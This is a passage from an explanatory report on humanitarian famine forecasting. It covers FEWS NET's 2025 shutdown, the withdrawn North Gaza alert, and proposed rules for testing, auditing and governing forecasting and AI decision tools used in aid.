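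FEWS NET's website and data went offline for the first time in the network's history in late January 2025, when the Trump administration froze most foreign aid. Michigan Public's *In 1985, famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan* (2025) reports that parts of the work resumed in mid-April and the website returned at the end of June. Many analysts kept following conditions informally while out of work, and most came back. The network's relaunch statement (FEWS NET, 2025) calls the interruption a "brief pause" but acknowledges gaps in data collection that its teams still had to fill. Management moved to the State Department as the administration dismantled USAID.

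The closure of FEWS NET left Ethiopia especially exposed because the government had already expelled the IPC in 2021, after the UN warned of human-caused famine. The country had now lost both of its main sources of hunger projections. Alex de Waal, a famine researcher at Tufts University, told Michigan Public that the lack of good data was "very scary" because Ethiopia was close to a major food crisis.

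De Waal values FEWS NET because it does not need a host government's cooperation in the way the IPC does. A government that wants to hide a famine can restrict what UN agencies see. But FEWS NET depends on the government that funds it, so an agency that switches between the two sources changes which government can interfere with its trigger.

In August 2026, FEWS NET left Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen out of its regular brief on food aid needs. In June, FEWS NET (2026) had expected Yemen alone to account for more than a tenth of the 115 to 125 million people in need across the countries it covers. In a statement on early warning data for famines, Rajiv Shah, president of the Rockefeller Foundation and a former head of USAID, said 38.1 million people in the three countries were facing crisis or worse.

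The State Department told NPR that coverage had always changed with need, policy priorities, access and cost. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now leads the charity Refugees International, believed the administration did not want its own system to document the damage from its aid cuts to all three countries. Bouscaren reports both accounts, but without a document showing why officials made the decision. On 31 August, after public criticism, the department said reporting on the three countries would resume in September.

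FEWS NET has not closed again. In November 2026 it projected that drought and conflict would push parts of Tigray, Amhara and Afar in Ethiopia into phase 4 early in 2027, according to allAfrica's *Drought, Conflict Threaten Emergency-Level Food Insecurity in Tigray, Amhara, Afar* (2026). But its coverage can shrink while it stays open. By late August it had published nothing on hunger in Gaza since the previous autumn.

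### The withdrawn alert on northern Gaza

A year before that gap in reporting began, a dispute over Gaza under the Biden administration had shown how much influence the US government had over FEWS NET. In November 2024, the network warned that famine would probably occur in the North Gaza governorate if Israel's near-total blockade of food continued. FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza* (2024) estimated that 75,000 to 95,000 people were still there in early November.

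In a stronger alert on 23 December, FEWS NET said that North Gaza had passed the famine thresholds for food consumption and acute malnutrition, as JTA reports, and that deaths could reach the third threshold as early as January. The next day the US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, publicly called the alert inaccurate and irresponsible. FEWS NET took it down that night, Jewish Insider (2024) reports, although a direct link still worked two days later.

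Lew argued that the alert used an outdated population figure of 65,000 to 75,000. Many people had fled south in the preceding weeks, and Lew put the number remaining at 7,000 to 15,000. Lew acknowledged that needs were "great" and said the United States was working with the UN and Israel to meet them.

USAID confirmed to the Associated Press that it had asked for the retraction. It said it had reviewed the alert before publication, found discrepancies in the population and other figures, and asked FEWS NET to explain how they affected the famine forecast. It had done this before Lew spoke. According to USAID, FEWS NET published the alert without resolving the concerns. Knickmeyer (2024) reports this account and those of the other parties in *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*.

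FEWS NET officials did not answer the Associated Press's questions at the time, so the alert is the main source for their case. According to the alert, the assessment would hold even if only 10,000 people remained. The network later said it was reviewing the alert and would publish an update in January.

Israel's foreign ministry accused FEWS NET of spreading lies. Israel said that it did not restrict aid and that most residents of the area had left. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, argued that the dispute over numbers distracted from Israel's blocking of food, and that USAID seemed to be letting politics interfere. Scott Paul of Oxfam America took no position on the data but accused Lew of using political power to undermine an expert agency.

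The population figure mattered, but less than one might infer from Lew's numbers. FEWS NET expected between two and 15 deaths a day from hunger and related illness at some point between January and March. At the famine threshold for mortality, that means two deaths a day in a population of 10,000 and 15 in a population of 75,000, so the range seems to cover almost all the uncertainty about how many people remained. However, Lew's estimate went as low as 7,000, and a smaller population would also have had more food per person, so USAID had good reason to ask for the calculation.

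That does not justify how the alert was withdrawn. USAID paid for the analysis, reviewed it and requested its removal, while the US government was Israel's main military backer. Neither Lew nor USAID cited a ruling by independent reviewers. Even if every objection was technically correct, outsiders could not tell whether FEWS NET withdrew the alert because of the evidence or because of pressure from its funder.

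A later finding on Gaza went through a different process. In August 2025, FEWS NET and the IPC jointly classified three governorates as in famine or heading for it, and the Famine Review Committee independently examined the evidence, according to FEWS NET (2025). Governments could still dispute the result, but they could not attribute it to one organisation's analysts.

### Rules for publishing, withdrawing and continuing forecasts

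A publication rule would give analysts the final decision on publication and let the funder comment in writing by a fixed deadline. The analysts would have to answer each comment and publish the exchange with the forecast. In December 2024, the rule would have required FEWS NET to show its results for populations of 7,000, 15,000 and 75,000. USAID could have put its concerns on the record but could not have prevented publication.

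Withdrawal needs a separate rule, because serious errors occur. Anyone, including an ambassador, could request a correction. The forecast would stay online with a notice that it was under review, and people independent of the forecaster and the funder would rule on the request within a few days. Similarly, scientific journals normally keep a retracted article available, mark it as retracted and explain why. The Famine Review Committee could rule on requests about famine alerts, though it would need enough staff to work quickly. Immediate removal would still make sense if the text endangered people, for example by revealing where they were hiding.

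Under this rule, agencies may divert food from people in greater need while a badly wrong famine alert remains online. A prominent notice and a short deadline would limit that risk. They would also have been better than what happened in December 2024, when the alert disappeared from the main site before any review was published.

To protect continuity, a funder could promise to give several months' notice before closing a service or dropping a country, and to publish its reasons. It could also keep copies of past data with another institution. Such copies would have let agencies continue to use old projections and test replacements in January 2025. A promise of notice would have required the State Department to announce and explain the omission of Somalia in August 2026 before aid workers discovered it on a map.

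Povey proposes that Congress set aside funds for FEWS NET, which would protect it from ordinary budget cuts. This would not guarantee continuity, because the 2025 freeze stopped even work that was already under contract. An agreement among several donors would offer more protection, because the others could keep a reduced service running if one withdrew. Such an agreement would also make it harder for a single government to have an alert removed, though donors might disagree over which countries to cover.

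Aid agencies can prepare without waiting for donors. They could choose a substitute for FEWS NET in advance, test it on past seasons, and agree on who decides when to switch.

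## What are the arguments for and against holding them to the same rules?

People harmed by a humanitarian forecast can rarely sue, vote out or question whoever made it. Supporters of equal treatment see this as a reason to test forecasts at least as strictly as the tools that doctors and banks use. Opponents reply that the tests would cost too much, take too long or require evidence that nobody can collect. Other critics think tests and audits do not go far enough.

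### The case for equal treatment

A tool's influence on a decision matters more than what people call it. The 1,300 households registered in Turkana faced the same payment threshold whether the agency called it a forecast or an eligibility rule. Canada's directive already reflects this principle, since it covers software that only gives a score to the official who decides.

The people affected also have less recourse than patients or borrowers. Patients can go to court and US borrowers can learn why a lender refused them, while a farmer whose district receives no early aid may never learn that a forecast was involved. In *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve compare humanitarian AI with aircraft and medicines, which people trust partly because outsiders check them. They want independent auditors to report any system that gives people no right to know about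 it or no way to challenge it.

Many of the people a system affects never use it. McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues point out in *SAFE AI Framework* that AI can exclude people across several organisations at once, faster than complaints can reveal it. Shared forecasts carry the same risk, because if five agencies rely on one projection and it misses a district, a family overlooked by one agency cannot turn to the other four.

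Mistakes also do more harm when aid is scarce, because money sent to the wrong district on the basis of a bad forecast is unlikely to be replaced. In 2026, 31 million people with severe needs received no aid because of underfunding and lack of access, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026).

The comparison with aircraft and medicines has limits, however. Regulators can ground a plane or refuse a drug, but none can withdraw a humanitarian forecast. Many of these forecasts are also free, so their producers can't pay for tests out of sales, as manufacturers can.

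### Is a forecast only advice?

Forecasters often describe their work as information for experts to weigh against everything else they know. In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, however, Vinck and Pham of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative argue that an overstretched organisation can quickly slide from taking advice to delegating the decision. A recommendation gains undue authority when it appears on a dashboard or matches what a funder expects.

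One example is a system that combines safeguarding reports, survey answers and location data to assign households a risk level. An error could affect whether a family gets help or a monitoring visit, and the family would not know how the system had classified it. The example is hypothetical, but the experiment with radiologists found the same kind of deference among trained professionals.

Some forecasts are only advice, like the Bangladesh flood model, which controlled no money. An agency can measure a forecast's influence by recording what staff would decide before they see it and what they decide afterwards. Frequent agreement alone proves little, because the forecast may be right. But if staff follow it just as often when it is wrong, they are providing little check on it.

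### Emergencies and the time a review takes

A review that takes months is useless to an agency that must act this week. In version 1.1 of SAFE AI, McElhinney and colleagues estimate that its whole process takes one to two days for a low-risk Tier 1 system and one to two weeks for Tier 2. They give no fixed time for Tier 3, where the work may continue for as long as the system runs.

The two-week estimate for Tier 2 looks optimistic. McElhinney and colleagues also advise agencies to hold several design workshops with residents, pay them for their time and budget for translation, and they do not accept a single consultation as co-design. All this would be hard to fit into two weeks, and OCHA's reviews of drought triggers in Burkina Faso and Niger each took about eight months.

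But agencies can do most reviews outside an emergency, for example by examining a drought trigger between rainy seasons. McElhinney and colleagues recommend using SAFE AI this way to prepare for sudden crises, especially for early warning and anticipatory action.

The objection is stronger for a tool that staff build after a war has begun. An aid agency could follow the US bank supervisors' approach to urgent, unvalidated models and add an expiry date. For 90 days, for example, it could use an unvalidated displacement model to decide where to position supplies, but not who receives them. After that, it would stop using the model unless a reviewer had approved it.

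### Who would pay?

The best figures on capacity come from the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), a survey of 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories. It found that 93% had used AI tools at work, but only 22% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. About 43% described their organisation's AI budget as very low.

A follow-up in January 2026 drew 1,729 responses. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) found that 95% of respondents had used AI and 23% reported a formal policy. The share reporting a policy was 39% among respondents from UN agencies and 13% among those from local organisations.

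These percentages count respondents rather than organisations, and several respondents may work for the same agency. The academy recruited them largely through its own networks and learning platform, so they are probably more comfortable with technology than most aid workers. Most used commercial tools such as ChatGPT, and fewer than 10% used AI for technical work such as machine learning or forecasting. The surveys therefore suggest that many organisations have not yet set rules even for everyday AI, but they provide little evidence of how well forecasters test their models.

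Aid money is also getting scarcer. PMNCH's *Global Funding Crisis Deepens* (2026) cites an OECD projection that development aid will fall by another 6.9% in 2026, its third year of decline. Al-Monitor's *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026) reports that, by early December, donors had provided about 71% of the $33 billion the UN sought for 2026. UNHCR warned in September that nearly 8.3 million refugees and other displaced people could lose its assistance, according to Al-Monitor's *8.3 mn refugees at risk due to 'severe' funding cuts* (2026).

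A thorough outside test can cost £150,000 (roughly $200,000), about half of the $410,000 that the Somali drought trigger released in January 2025. At that price, testing all 25 frameworks that the UN's emergency fund supports would cost about $5 million, or 4% of the $124.7 million committed to them.

A test is more likely to be worth its price if the tool covers many people. In the earlier invented drought example, replacing the strict trigger with the moderate one saved $360 per family over 100 seasons, or $3.60 per season. If a $200,000 test led to that change in a scheme covering 50,000 families, the combined savings to the families and the agency would exceed the cost of the test in just over one season. In a scheme with 1,300 households, like the one in Turkana, that would take more than 40 seasons.

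Small schemes should not have to pay for full tests. The supplier of a widely used forecast could commission one test and publish the results for every user, and donors could pay for the test if the forecast is free. A local charity would then only need to check that the forecast and threshold suit its area.

In *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?*, Parkinson (2026) supports "right-sized" governance and audits, and argues that organisations with the mandate and resources should bear the risk instead of local ones. Funders have done little about this so far. Parkinson cites an analysis in which 84% of nonprofits needed funding to develop and expand AI tools, but only 17% said their funders had engaged them on AI.

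SAFE AI scales its requirements to a system's risk, not to the size of the organisation, so a village charity that scores households would have the same duties as WFP. This is fair to the families, who lose just as much from a small charity's mistake, but it works only if someone helps the charity comply.

### Too few crises to test on

Michigan Medicine tested the Epic sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, but a drought trigger may have only a handful of past droughts to be tested against. With one rainy season a year and a drought every fifth year, 25 years of records contain about five droughts.

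Suppose the trigger would have detected four of those five droughts, a recall of 80%. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, runs from 28% to 99%, so the trigger could be poor or excellent. If it had detected 400 of 500 droughts, the interval would be about 76% to 83%. Requiring an interval that narrow would rule out almost every drought trigger, including the good ones.

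Testers can get more from the available evidence in several ways:

- They can combine results from many districts, although one drought often affects neighbouring districts, so ten districts do not provide ten times the evidence.
- They can include milder dry seasons, which are more common. A tool that predicts these well may still miss severe droughts, as Google's flood model missed more of the larger floods.
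- They can test parts of the scheme separately, by checking rainfall forecasts every month and running drills to see how quickly cash arrives.

The remaining uncertainty should affect how an agency uses the trigger. An agency with data on only five past droughts could start with cash and leave riskier measures until it has more evidence. It can also publish the misses and false alarms with the interval.

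The rarity of crises doesn't justify exempting household scores from the same rules, because an agency that rejects thousands of families can visit a random sample of them and assess them against its own criteria. If it visits 400 rejected families and finds that 10% should have qualified, that estimate is accurate to within about three percentage points.

*Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* (Heilprin, 2026) reports that aid cuts are weakening the information systems agencies use to determine who needs help most. With fewer surveys, agencies have less evidence to check whether their models' forecasts are right, though they may rely on those models more.

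### Human planners and expert panels

Planners who work without a model do not have to validate their figures, which have been less accurate on average than Foresight's. If only models must pass a test, an agency may drop an imperfect model and return to a worse method. The solution is to score the planners' figures too, which takes little work because an agency can archive each figure and compare it with the outcome a year later. A model would then have to improve on current practice and on a simple rule, but would not have to be perfect.

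There is some reason to examine a shared model more closely than a single planner, because one fault in the model can affect several countries' plans. Staff confidence in the model can't replace testing it. In the January 2026 survey, 54% of respondents believed that AI had led to better decisions, up from 38% the year before, but neither survey measured the decisions themselves.

Rules written only for AI would not cover IPC and FEWS NET projections, which expert panels produce. An agency might also avoid such rules by having an analyst approve a model's output. This is a good argument against AI-only rules, but not against treating forecasting tools like other decision-support systems, since neither the US banking guidance nor Canada's directive is limited to AI.

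Software does need stricter change control, however. Expert panels change their members and methods too, but a software update can alter every forecast overnight.

### The Harvard criticism

Some critics of the usual safeguards want stronger rules. In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham (2026) respond to an argument that ethical AI could help agencies cope with shrinking aid. They accept that AI can help with translation and analysis, but their main concern is who has authority over data and decisions, and what remedy people have when something goes wrong.

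Some argue that several common safeguards protect people less than agencies assume. Encryption protects data in storage or transit, but an AI model has to process readable data. After names are removed, someone can still identify people by combining datasets, or draw harmful conclusions about a whole community. Consent means little if a family has to hand over its data to receive help. Even if these safeguards worked perfectly, they would not settle who may approve a new use of the data or what an agency owes someone it has harmed.

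Vinck and Pham call for enforceable legal rules on how much data agencies collect, how long they keep it, who can access it, and how they respond to incidents and limit harm. These rules would matter more for household scores than for rainfall triggers, which may use no personal data.

Their point about authority does apply to rainfall triggers. They consider consultation insufficient if outsiders still choose the model and decide how much risk to accept, and setting a drought threshold is this kind of decision. Residents who can comment on the choice of seeds or cash, but not on the threshold, have no say in whether aid comes.

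Vinck and Pham also set conditions for human review. Reviewers need the authority to intervene, an understanding of the system and its context, and records of its inputs and outputs. They would let a system's output determine access to aid only if people can appeal and someone has clear authority to reverse the decision. For a household score, an agency can meet this condition by reassessing the family. For an automatic drought payment, a quick review of missed payments would have to replace the appeal.

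The proposal's main weakness is enforcement, because the article does not name a court or regulator to enforce the obligations, and UN agencies are immune from most lawsuits. Donors could write the obligations into grants, but then only donors could enforce them. To give families a remedy, an agency would also have to accept binding decisions from an independent complaints body.

The article's evidence comes mostly from systems that handle personal data or deliver aid. Vinck and Pham cite a cash and voucher programme in north-east Nigeria as an example of digital systems deepening exclusion. This evidence supports strict rules for household scores, but it does not show how often district forecasts cause similar harm.

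### Could audits protect bad tools?

An audit can do harm by making a tool look acceptable when the agency should have refused it. McElhinney and colleagues describe a related danger, "participation washing", in which an agency consults residents but gives them no real power to decide. They treat this as a failure of governance and consider abandoning an AI system a legitimate outcome when residents object.

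Audits could be misused in the same way. For example, the developer of a migration forecast could cite a favourable audit of its accuracy in response to critics who were worried about how border agencies might use the forecast.

One argument for independent assurance adds to this concern. McElhinney and colleagues expect that, after a failure, the question would change from "Why did you do this?" to "Did you follow the standard?" They see this as an advantage because no single agency would bear all the responsibility. But a family that lost its aid may care more about the first question, and an agency should have to answer it even if it followed every rule.

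OCHA's report on its Burkina Faso trigger shows how a review could be used to deflect criticism. A donor who read only that the trigger was "ready to be piloted" would not have known about the ethical reviewer's objections. There is no evidence that OCHA used the review this way.

Dropping audits would not stop agencies from using bad tools. A better safeguard is to review a tool's purpose before its accuracy, and to let reviewers reject the tool. Any approval should specify the permitted use and expire after a set time. Agencies should publish rejections so a developer cannot quietly offer a rejected tool to another agency. Vinck and Pham go further and argue that some uses of AI should be banned.

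### Three ways to write the rules

Policymakers could apply the rules used in other fields, keep the same principles but adapt the tests to rare events, or write separate rules for each use. The table shows what each approach could require of a rainfall trigger used to release cash payments and a score used to select households.

| Approach | Rainfall trigger | Household score |
|---|---|---|
| Same rules, using Canada's directive as the model | Outside review before launch, with at least a summary published; an official approves each payment if the potential impact is high | Outside review, bias testing, an explanation for rejected families and a way to challenge the decision; a human final decision if the potential impact is high |
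| Same principles, adapted tests | Misses and false alarms reported with confidence intervals; comparison with a simple rule; approval of the threshold before the season | Visits to random samples of accepted and rejected families; error rates for each group; a way to appeal |
| Separate rules by use | Lighter tests for cash than for evacuation; results published for each district; quick review of missed payments | Explanation and appeal for every family; no use of the score if the agency cannot provide them |

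Other fields do not agree on one set of rules, which makes it harder to apply the same rules to forecasting tools. Canada's directive suits household scores well but rainfall triggers less well, because having an official approve every payment could delay the money.

Adapted tests would let agencies use a trigger despite limited evidence, but they could also become an excuse for weak testing. A minimum standard would help, such as requiring a trigger to do better than one that activates equally often but at random. If droughts occur in one season out of five, 20% of random alarms would be correct, so a trigger whose alarms are right 25% of the time has shown little skill, especially over a short record.

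Separate rules can account for how much harm a false alarm does, which differs between cash payments and evacuations. But a forecast's use can change, as when planners adopt a displacement forecast for an annual budget and a donor later uses it to release money. Each new use should therefore require a new classification and, if necessary, further tests before it begins.

An agency could combine adapted tests of a forecasting tool with separate rules for its use. For a rainfall trigger, the tests would measure how often it fails, and the rules would determine what residents can do when it does. A household score needs fewer concessions than a trigger because the agency has enough cases to test it and can contact the families it rejects. If the agency cannot offer those families an appeal, it could still use the data to estimate how much aid a district needs and choose the recipients another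 way.
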